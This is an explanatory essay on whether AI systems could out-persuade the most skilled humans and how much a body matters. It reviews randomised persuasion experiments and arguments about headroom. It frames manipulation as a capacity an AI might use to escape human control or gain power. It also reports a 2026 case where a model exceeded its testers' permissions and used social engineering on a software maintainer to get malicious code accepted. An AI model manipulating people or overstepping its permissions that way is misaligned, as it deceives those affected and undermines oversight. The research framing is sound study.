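# Could an AI influence people better than the most skilled humans, and would it need a body?

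## What is being asked, and how influence is measured

Superhuman influence is the ability to change what people believe, want or do clearly better than the best humans can, across several kinds of influence rather than just one. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an AI system could achieve this, and about how much the lack of a body would limit it. The systems in question are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which reply to people in text and increasingly in speech.

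Suppose an official must decide by evening whether to sign an order, or a general must decide whether to move his troops, or a crowd outside a ministry must decide whether to go home. The most gifted human manipulator available, who can be there in person, pushes for one decision, and an AI system that can only talk pushes for the opposite. The question is which of the two would succeed.

Answers to this question often conflate three claims. The first is that an AI system might beat skilled humans at a narrow task, such as changing a stranger's opinion in a typed chat. The second is that it might exceed the best humans at influence in general. The third is that it might turn influence into power, which takes more than agreement, because a general who agrees still needs officers who will obey him. Most of the direct evidence concerns the narrow task. In recent text contests, AI systems shifted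 opinions more than champion debaters did. There is much less evidence about influence in general, and even less about power.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified capacities, which he called superpowers, that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists six: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the system escape human control, win support and steer people towards actions that served its goals. Bostrom defined these superpowers relative to the other agents around. An AI system that is more persuasive than every human diplomat has no great advantage if each diplomat has an equally good system to help. Being better than the best humans is therefore a different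 test from being better than the opponents the system actually faces, and a system could pass one and fail the other.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast about AI persuasion in an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He expected AI to become superhuman at persuading people long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and thought that strange outcomes might follow. He did not define superhuman persuasion or give a date. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview recorded in October 2025, he was more worried about accidental AI persuasion than an intentional takeover.

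### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word more broadly. They divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and count two kinds of persuasion: rational persuasion, which relies on evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents the facts. The broader sense suits a question about who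 gets their way, since a good manipulator will also use a true argument when one is available. It is also more practical, because the two kinds are hard to separate in real conversations, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

Philosophers have struggled for decades to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) imagines that Irving has run out of good reasons to offer Tonya, so he tries charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, making her doubt her own judgement, and threatening to withdraw his friendship. Some accounts hold that such tactics bypass reason, others that they are trickery, and others that they are a kind of pressure short of coercion. Each account fits some of Irving's tactics but has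 trouble with the rest. The trickery account, for example, leaves out a teenager who nags for a new phone without deceiving anyone, though many people would call that manipulative. Under the definition given above, honest nagging counts as persuasion, not manipulation. A philosopher could object to that, but it matters little for comparing persuaders, because the broader term covers nagging either way.

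*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion broadly to include talking one person round, running mass campaigns, capturing attention, building relationships and founding new ideologies or religions. A second essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), excludes unskilled coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun, and unskilled payment. The word "unskilled" seems to leave room for well-judged threats and for well-timed bribes to the right person, both of which great manipulators have used.

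### How good is "better than the best"?

Linch sorts persuasive ability into tiers, which he himself calls crude:

- the median human;
- the median professional at his or her own task, for instance a salesperson making a sale, a marketer marketing or a diplomat in a negotiation;
- peak human level, with examples such as Henry Kissinger or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk, Donald Trump on television and in tweets, and the top comedians at comedy;
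- superhuman, meaning meaningfully better than peak human level in several important dimensions.

Peak human level, on this scheme, combines the abilities of different people. Nobody on the list was the best at everything on it, and there is no reason to think that Kissinger could have done what Clinton did in a diner. Linch's central examples of superhuman persuasion are systems substantially better than Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Some people would still resist such systems. Linch says explicitly that superhuman persuasion need not involve inputs that hijack a person's thinking the way an exploit hijacks a program.

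If an AI system beat a hundred professional canvassers at changing strangers' minds in a short typed chat, it would rank lower on the tiers than the result suggests. The canvassers may be good without being among the best at influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who ran contests of this sort in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might fare better than the people they tested. A chat with an assigned stranger on an assigned topic also leaves out much of what a great negotiator does. Her edge may lie in knowing whom to see first, what to leave unsaid for a month, and when the other side is tired enough to settle. A narrow task can also reward something other than social skill, such as the speed at which a persuader produces written content (throughput).

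Commentators who agree about the data disagree about whether to call AI persuasion superhuman. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the most advanced AI models as superhuman at persuasion on paper, because they have beaten the best humans researchers could find, but argues that this ability has not shown up in the world. By Linch's tiers, "superhuman" is the wrong word even on paper, because the contests cover only one kind of influence. Linch places the AI systems of mid-2026 between professional and peak human level in laboratory settings, and between the median human and the median professional in the real world. Both placings are one analyst's judgement and open to dispute, but giving two is surely better than giving one, because a single grade would average abilities that may have little to do with each other.

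### What a body contributes

Embodiment is having a physical form that others can perceive and that can sense and act in the same space. A body brings at least five separate things, and a researcher can study each without the others, so "Does it need a body?" is a poor question as it stands.

Two substitutes for a body already exist. An AI system can speak on a call through an avatar (a synthetic voice or moving face), and a human proxy can act on its behalf in the physical world or within institutions.

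| Part of embodiment | Example | Voice or video avatar | Human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving faces and voices | Noticing that the official hesitates before "yes" | Yes, for whatever sound and picture the call carries | Yes, but the AI system learns only what the proxy or a device passes on |
| Expressing oneself through face and voice | Sounding calm when the news is bad | Yes, synthetically | Yes, within the proxy's own talent |
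| Touch and co-presence (being in the same physical place) | A handshake, or six hours in the same room | No | Yes |
| Recognition as a person with standing | Being the minister's old friend | Not by itself, though an impersonator can fake it | Yes, as far as the proxy's own standing goes |
| Acting, giving or threatening physically | Handing over cash, blocking a door | No | Yes, if the proxy is willing |

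Standing is the recognised role, reputation or relationship that makes others listen to someone. It fits least well under the heading of a body, since a columnist whom the general has read for twenty years has standing even if they have never met, and a stranger who bursts into the general's office has none. An AI system could in principle earn some standing by giving a minister good advice for a year. It could also help someone fake it. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. Standing still belongs on the list because in ordinary life it is attached to a person, and people may refuse to grant it to anything else.

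Physical action is also a mixed case. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues judged that AI systems could not coerce people by physical force, but added that robotics might change this. Many gifts and threats, however, require no physical action, such as a bank transfer or a threat to publish someone's letters.

A proxy fills every row of the table, but the AI system first has to recruit one through persuasion, payment or deception, and that person may garble the message or lose their nerve. AISI describes a small example from the summer of 2026. A model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond what its testers had allowed and used social engineering, which means tricking people into granting access, to try to get the human maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The model had only words to influence the maintainer, who had the authority to accept the code.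 Much of the question about bodies therefore depends on whether the system can influence one person enough to have them act physically on its behalf and lend it their reputation.

### What makes a crisis different

A crisis is a situation with high stakes, little time and uncertainty about what others will do. Ordinary sales calls and online surveys have none of these features to any great degree.

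The uncertainty about others deserves the most attention. Linch lists changing what people think others believe or will do as one form of persuasion, and his example is a coup. If each general comes to believe that all the other generals support the coup, each has a reason to join, and their joining makes the belief true. A persuader can achieve this without changing what any general wants or convincing anyone that the coup is a good idea. A shortage of time might favour an adviser whom the general already trusts, since nobody new has time to earn that trust, or it might favour a system that can talk to forty officers in the same ten minutes.

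### How an experiment measures influence

Reading a chatbot's arguments is a weak test of whether they persuade people. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK institute explains that automated checks can spot a persuasive argument in a model's output, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it, what that person already thought and the context. Randomised trials with real people are therefore preferred.

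An invented example shows how they work. Researchers ask 600 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. They then randomly assign the people to three groups of 200. One group talks with an AI persuader, another talks with a human persuader, and the control group chats with an AI about gardening. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. The average in every group was 40 at the start, and it is now 52 in the AI group, 49 in the human group and 43 in the control group.

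The gardeners' three-point shift shows why a control group is needed. People's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and the persuader shouldn't get credit for that drift. The AI persuader's effect is therefore 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points, and the human's is 49 − 43 = 6. With random assignment, stubborn people or people who already like cycling can end up concentrated in one group only by chance.

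A confidence interval accounts for chance. Suppose individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points in every group. The standard error of a difference between two groups is then √(20²/200 + 20²/200) = 2 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated difference. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. The interval is roughly 5.1 to 12.9 points for the AI persuader and 2.1 to 9.9 for the human. Both intervals are above zero, so both persuaders had more effect than gardening.

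The AI's lead over the human is 3 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 6.9. That range includes zero, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the AI beat the human, even though the AI's result is 50% larger. With 2,000 people in each group, the same lead would have an interval from about 1.8 to 4.2 and would be good evidence that the AI did better. Comparing two persuaders therefore requires a much larger sample than testing whether persuasion works at all.

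Hackenburg and colleagues follow this pattern with refinements. Their persuadees, the people whose minds the persuaders try to change, rate a British policy on three 0–100 items before and after a text conversation, and nobody tells them whether their partner is a human or a machine. The control is a chat with an AI on a neutral topic. To estimate the effect they fit a model of the form

final rating = starting rating + issue + group + number of earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee + chance

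with a weight on each measured quantity. The "group" term is the percentage-point effect. The "persuader" term allows for the fact that one gifted canvasser with fifty conversations is not fifty gifted canvassers. When the researchers turn from opinions to behaviour, they give people a £1 bonus and record how much of it goes to charity, so that one percentage point is a penny per person on average.

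An average effect of nine percentage points may mean that everyone moved by nine points, or that a tenth of them moved by ninety and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. The average might be most of what a referendum campaign wants to know, but it is a poor guide for the general, because he is one person and did not volunteer for a study. Tadepalli makes the related point that experimental subjects volunteer their attention, whereas a canvasser at the door has to win it.

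Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. A shift that size changes a decision only for someone who was already close to switching.

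## Arguments about how far persuasion can exceed the best humans

No known persuader is clearly better than the best humans, so people who argue about whether one could exist have to reason from how people differ, how machines learn, and how much words can achieve. They disagree about headroom, the distance between peak human level and the most that any persuader could achieve. An AI system that beats canvassers in a typed chat might already be close to that limit.

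### Reasons to expect headroom

The combination argument starts from the observation that different people fall for different persuaders. One man joins a sect because of its gentle founder, while his brother finds the founder ridiculous and hands his savings to a brisk financial adviser. The other premise is that a single AI system could have the skills of every gifted persuader and use whichever suited the person it was talking to. The conclusion is that such a system would persuade most people, which no human persuader does.

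How much the system gains from combining the skills of many persuaders depends on how much the groups they can win over overlap. Suppose ten gifted persuaders can each win over 20% of a population. If a person's susceptibility to each persuader is independent of their susceptibility to the others, at least one of the ten could win over 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the population. If the same 20% falls for all ten, combining them adds nothing. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has tested ten such persuaders on the same population.

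The best reply to the combination argument is that the skills may not combine. A large man's threat works partly because of his size, and a child's plea works because she is a child. An AI system that has learned to talk like both has neither advantage. It also can't try ten personalities in turn on an official who must decide by evening, because two failed pitches will put her on her guard. It has to choose well at the start, so the combination argument depends on the system's skill at reading people.

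Another argument is that AI systems could get far more practice than any human. People get better at persuasion by doing it, but someone who had ten serious conversations a day for forty years would have only 146,000. Copies of an AI system can hold millions, and if developers train on the results, every copy benefits from what any of them learned. *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, gives a rough estimate of the cost. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with paid participants, about two hundred times as many conversations as the person would have in forty years.

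An AI system should perhaps be compared with whole professions rather than with one person's career. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that professions have long worked on refining persuasion, so an AI system may find little to improve in the best human messages. An advertiser, for example, learns from campaigns that failed before she was born. However, professions pass on slogans and rules of thumb much more easily than timing or tact, which people mostly learn by practising.

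An AI also doesn't necessarily learn from the conversations it has. A language model gets much of its knowledge of people from reading what they wrote, which prepares it much better to predict what someone will say next than to change what they will do. The contests so far don't clearly show that AI persuades through practised social skill either. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's lead to how much information it supplied and how fast, and coached experts tied with an AI limited to human speed and message length.

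If its premises hold, the simulation argument allows AI to exceed the best human persuaders by the largest margin of the three. A persuader who could test arguments on an accurate copy of the target would discard the ones that failed. An AI system might build something like this copy from a person's messages, posts and past choices, then begin the real conversation with an argument that had already worked on the copy.

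How faithful does the copy have to be? Suppose, with invented numbers, that possible messages differ in their effect on the general with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that the system's predictions correlate with the true effects at a level r. If both follow bell curves, choosing the message with the best prediction out of n gains, on average,

r × 4 × m(n)

points over a message picked at random. Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, about 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.86 for a million. A mediocre model of the general, with r = 0.3, gains 3.9 points from a thousand candidates and 5.8 from a million. A very good one, with r = 0.9, gains 11.7 points from only a thousand. Tripling the accuracy of the model is worth far more than searching a thousand times as many messages.

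So a sceptic has a stronger case against the model of the person than against the search. The general's reaction depends on whether he slept, what his wife told him at breakfast, and a dozen other things that left no trace in his email. Small prediction errors also compound over a long conversation, as they do in weather forecasting. That comparison goes a bit too far, though, because a persuader can adjust after each reply and doesn't need to forecast the whole conversation. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the wider assumption, which writers often leave unstated, that there is "ample headroom" above humans in virtually every domain.

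### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Humans began doing advanced mathematics only recently, but they have been persuading each other for as long as they have been able to talk. Those who persuaded well, and those who were hard to fool, presumably left more descendants. On this view, natural selection has already made the easy improvements in persuasion, so AI systems should overtake humans at mathematics long before they overtake them at persuasion, and by a wider margin. Altman's forecast suggests a very different order. Linch has moved slightly towards the sceptics and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. He changed his view because of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, not because of the evolutionary argument.

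The evolution argument holds that humans are good at both persuading and resisting persuasion. From the resistance, Barnes concludes that a short exchange with an untrusted party should not easily change what people do in important matters. Evolved suspicion gives less protection against someone who has earned trust. Barnes suspects that friends and partners shift people's views much more than strangers do, and that human persuaders are limited mainly by the time they can spend with each person. An AI companion does not have that limit. Selection also worked within constraints, such as skull size and one conversation at a time, so an AI might still persuade better than humans, just as buses are faster than humans even though humans evolved to run.

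The input-output argument is that what a mind can achieve depends on what it has to work with. A superhuman chess player with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre opponent, and an AI system confined to text lacks many of the means of influence that a human manipulator has. The economist Bryan Caplan gave an extreme version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He was confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, saying that "words don't work that way."

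Chess players have tested part of the analogy. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a blogger and amateur player, played the engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed and found that Stockfish could not reliably win without its queen. Stockfish plays as though its opponent will never blunder, so from a losing position it passes up traps that would catch a human. Developers then tuned versions of another engine, Leela, for games played with missing pieces. The Spectator reported that one version, playing without a knight, beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in online blitz. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the bots now beat grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games when playing without a rook, and a human needs to be close to International Master strength to break even in blitz against the bot that plays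 without a queen.

A handicap therefore reduces a machine's chances of winning much less when its developers prepare it for fallible humans. That weakens the input-output argument but doesn't refute it. By the usual count a queen is worth 9 of a side's 39 points, so losing it is a much smaller handicap than losing half the pieces. The general can also hang up, while a chess opponent has to stay at the board. Caplan's example is too extreme in the other direction. It allows only ten words and asks for suicide, which is about the hardest thing to ask for, while an hour's talk runs to some 9,000 words and the official only has to sign an order that was already on her desk.

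People who think that text alone might be enough sometimes cite the AI-box role-plays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He played an AI confined to a text channel, a volunteer played the gatekeeper meant to keep it there, and some gatekeepers let it out. This is weak evidence because Yudkowsky ran only a few trials, the players did not publish the transcripts, and they were all humans who knew that no dangerous machine existed. Barnes says the role-plays may indicate what the most charismatic humans can do, but acknowledges that details of the setup might not apply in other circumstances.

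According to the feedback argument, persuasion should lag behind other skills if AI systems improve mostly where feedback is fast and reliable. A computer can mark a mathematics answer in a moment, so developers can give a model millions of graded attempts. Attempts at persuasion are much harder to mark. Researchers can ask people what they think straight after a chat, but the answers may be mere politeness. The outcome that matters, such as whether a general moved his troops, comes later, happens once and has many other causes. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test case because it is one of the few fuzzy tasks on which researchers can compare evaluation scores with events outside the laboratory.

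Even quick feedback is noisy. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trainer needs about 3,100 conversations with each of two tactics before a one-point difference between them exceeds the 95% margin of error. Barnes's 30 million chats would be enough for nearly 5,000 such comparisons, run one at a time. A trainer could learn a lot from them about people in general, but little about how a specific kind of person responds in a specific situation.

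Money solves part of this problem, and $100 million is not a large sum for a leading AI company. Advertisers already run split tests, researchers can send follow-up surveys, and chatbot companies can see which users come back or write that they have changed their minds. Barnes also thinks machine learning is fairly well suited to persuasion over minutes or hours, because the task is short and models can imitate skilled humans. Developers can also train a model on simulated people, though it may learn tricks that work only in the simulation.

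According to the exchange argument, much of what looks like persuasion is trade. An employee works late for a manager who controls promotions, and a guest agrees with a host whose dinners he enjoys. An AI system without money, status or companionship to offer has little to trade, so it can succeed only where talk alone is enough.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that a persuader can gain influence by arranging trades between other people, without owning what they trade. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post carried almost no formal authority and two men had just lost their seats because they held it. The Senate allocated committee places largely by seniority, so many senators sat on committees they did not much want. Johnson treated all 203 places as possible swaps, got senators the ones they valued more, and gained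 influence in return, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI system that knew what thousands of people wanted could find far more deals than Johnson could, and Binder concludes that this kind of honest persuasion could by itself be substantially superhuman.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will usually benefit from trusting a very capable AI system's advice, even though they imagine persuasion as coming from a salesman whose interests differ from theirs. The danger is that they won't notice when the advice is bad.

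Unlike an AI broker, Johnson had a Senate vote and a title, and anyone who broke a promise to him would have to face him again the next week. An AI system would have to convince each side that the other would deliver. Binder also expects competition between brokers to shrink the cut each can take, unless small advantages compound until one broker dominates. More troublingly, he observes that every deal can benefit the people who make it while the deals together give the AI system more power than any of them wanted it to have.

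The fingerprint argument is easiest to see in art forgery. A forger has to match the paint, the canvas, the cracks and the paperwork, while the buyer's expert needs to find only one mismatch and can use tests invented after the forgery was made. Similarly, an AI system can reproduce the few features that make human persuasion effective much more easily than it can reproduce everything incidental about a human. People who look closely will discover that it is an AI and then give its words less weight.

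But a fingerprint only helps if someone looks for it in time, and an official with a deadline this evening may not check who is really calling. In 2021 Barnes wrote that OpenAI's researchers already found it hard to tell short news articles by GPT-3, an early language model, from articles by humans. The fingerprint argument is also mainly about impersonation, so it has little force against an adviser that everyone knows to be an AI system and consults anyway.

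### Levels of superpersuasion

Participants in online debates have proposed a scale of persuasive ability that extends past Linch's tiers to outright control. The arguments concern different levels of this scale, and some of the disagreement seems to arise because people have different levels in mind.

| Level | What the AI system could do | Arguments for reaching it | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
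| Subhuman | Convince people of some things, but less well than a capable salesman | Already reached | None |
| Ordinary human | Match a capable salesman, or a friend who badly wants something | Practice | Exchange, fingerprint |
| Charismatic leader | Win people to a cause they had never considered, as the most persuasive humans have | Combination, practice | Feedback, exchange, fingerprint |
| Leader with a separate appeal to each follower | Do the same with a great many people at once | Scale, simulation | Evolution, feedback |
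| Hypnotic | Get people to do things they would never normally do, by means that seem uncanny | Simulation | Evolution, input-output |
| Arbitrary behavioural control | Produce any action the body is capable of | An extreme form of simulation | Input-output |

Evolution does not rule out persuasion at the level of a charismatic leader, since humans have reached it. The exchange argument is more serious, because famous leaders also had parties, posters, money and often a discontented public that was waiting for somebody like them. An AI system that spoke as well as they did would not automatically have any of these.

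Superhuman influence in the sense used here begins around the next rung, where the system makes a separate appeal to every follower. The system needs access to all those people, which its operator could restrict. It is also unclear how much personalizing each appeal adds. If people fall into a hundred or so types in how they respond to persuasion, campaigns that already divide their audiences into groups get most of the benefit. The simulation argument applies fully if people differ more than that.

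Barnes proposed a test for what she called highly competent persuasion, which would fall somewhere between this rung and the hypnotic one. In the test, a person is warned that an AI avatar may lie and can fake its sources, then talks to it for as long as they like. The system passes if, about half the time, the person trusts it above other sources of information for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She gave 30% to an AI companion with as much sway over someone's opinions as a charismatic partner, and another 30% to an assistant that people let filter most of their information. She described these numbers as very made-up, but she did rate the two slower ways of gaining trust as more likely than quickly winning over a wary stranger.

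Human hypnosis is a poor precedent for the hypnotic level, because it seems to need a suggestible and willing person. Barnes mentions MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research programme, as an attempt at extreme manipulation that had little success, although she doubts the agency ran it well.

The argument that an AI could make a person do anything is that every action a body can perform has some brain state that would lead to it, and the right input might produce that state. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to make the cells sensitive to light and then shine light on the brain. Barnes notes that brain damage can leave people utterly convinced of bizarre things, such as that they do not exist, but that inducing a chosen belief seems much harder. Engineers can craft inputs that make an AI model misbehave because they can inspect its internal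 parameters, but nobody has a copy of the general's brain to inspect. Caplan's ten words belong to this most extreme level of influence, so someone can agree with him about them and still expect an AI system to be more persuasive than Bill Clinton.

### What each argument predicts

- If the combination argument is right, different people yield to different persuaders, and a system that switches styles does clearly better than it would with its single best style. If the same people resist everyone, the argument fails.
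- If practice matters, models that developers have trained on live conversations should keep improving after they pass human experts, and should keep their lead when they have to write at human speed and length.
- The simulation argument needs AI systems to predict which message will move a particular person, and needs tailored messages to beat the best general one by a wide margin.
- If evolution has left little room, each new generation of models should gain less as it nears the best humans, and short exchanges with distrusted strangers should rarely change costly decisions.
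- On the input-output view, limits on words or channel should cut an AI system's influence sharply, and voice, video or a physical presence should restore much of it.
- If poor feedback is the obstacle, AI systems should do best on opinions that people state right after a chat, and much worse on what people do weeks later.
- The exchange argument implies that AI systems fall behind skilled humans when something real is at stake between the parties, unless the system has resources of its own or can broker deals between others.
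- If the fingerprint argument holds, people with time and a reason to check should identify an AI impostor, and its influence should drop once they do.

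## Text contests between AI and skilled human persuaders

Most experiments comparing AI and human persuaders use typed conversation, which is cheap to run and makes it easy to hide whether the writer is an AI or a human. In about two years, the results have gone from a rough tie between AI and ordinary people to a clear AI lead over champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Whether AI would also beat the best human manipulators depends a lot on how it gained that lead.

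### From a tie to a lead over ordinary people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Each result was converted to Hedges' g, which is the difference between the average persuasive effects of the models and the humans, divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. The pooled g was 0.02, which chance could easily explain.

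The studies behind that average had widely varying results, and Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation came from real differences between the studies. Four of the seven tested single written messages instead of conversations, and three of those four used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already well behind the best models when the search for studies closed in May 2025. The tie is therefore partly a result of testing early models on short messages.

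The pool included the best-known evidence for personalised AI persuasion, a debating experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people argued an assigned side of questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received a short profile of the person, giving their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with a profile raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human who had none. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% (1.81/2.81) of the cases where the two differed. Without the profile, GPT-4 had no clear lead (the estimated increase in odds was 22%, with an interval from −16% to +77%). Human opponents were no more persuasive with the profile than without it.

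The article originally reported that GPT-4 with a profile also significantly beat GPT-4 without one, but this was due to a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 and wrote that the comparison cannot establish an advantage from personalisation. GPT-4's lead over humans still holds, but the personal details may not be the reason for it.

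Neither side in those debates had money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders whenever a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. On each of ten questions, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Most of this difference came from questions where the persuader argued for the wrong answer, on which Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer.

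In the same experiment, Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further one. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude followed it 60.5% of the time afterwards, against 72.6% otherwise. Those who had done the same with a human persuader followed the human almost as often as before. One possible reason is that Claude repeated its rhetorical patterns much more than the humans did, so people came to recognise them. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the humans, and its persuasiveness also declined from question to question.

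Experienced debaters could still match models of that period. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, staged 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, and 20 experienced debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth among the 21 contestants. It scored higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and originality. The raters were spectators, and it is easier to stay detached when watching a debate than when a debater is trying to change your mind.

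### What made the chatbots persuasive

Other experiments measured how much a chatbot could change people's minds, without comparing it to human persuaders. Linch describes a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to talk people out of such beliefs had been far less effective. But because the experiment included no human persuaders, it's hard to know how much of the effect came from the chatbot's skill and how much from simply having a patient, well-informed partner.

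Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports shifts of about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, roughly a third of which remained a month later. One of the researchers who ran the experiment told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. The shift was more than ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, presumably because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier but had hardly thought about psychedelics policy. The official with an order to sign by evening may likewise be easier to persuade if the question is new to her.

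According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so knowing didn't protect them completely. But a shift of two or three points is also about what one would expect if people are fairly good at resisting strangers on matters they care about.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested on a much larger scale what makes AI persuasive. They collected nearly 77,000 responses from conversations in which 19 models argued about 707 British political issues, and varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 percentage points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6. Moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's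 own values, and deep canvassing, which gets people to talk about their experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction, despite their good reputation among political campaigners.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and always less than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The simulation argument depends on tailored messages being much more persuasive, so these results count against it, though weakly. The models in the 2025 experiments had only a person's rating of the issue, a few sentences explaining that rating, and in some versions nine facts such as age and party. An adviser who has read ten years of the general's email would know much more about him.

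The effect of training partly supports the practice argument. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released the previous summer. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage had effects 3.5 points apart, while a tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points.

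More persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers asked the newer GPT-4o for facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

### Five classes of human opponent

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested leading models against much stronger human persuaders. They recruited five classes of persuader and ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three experiments concerned British policies, and the fourth concerned donations to charity. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the policy experiments, the researchers told every model to argue with facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

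| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Members of an online research panel | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | World championship competitors, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | Debaters who trained with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
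| Professional canvassers (19) | Staff of a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and win cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. Their conversations moved persuadees by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and the AI's effect was nearly twice as large.

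Some of the rules worked against the humans. To keep out AI-written text, the platform blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. In an ordinary online chat, a canvasser could paste in a paragraph refined over many earlier conversations. The debaters also got no feedback on their persuasiveness before the first experiment, though they had practised on real persuadees for about an hour and a half.

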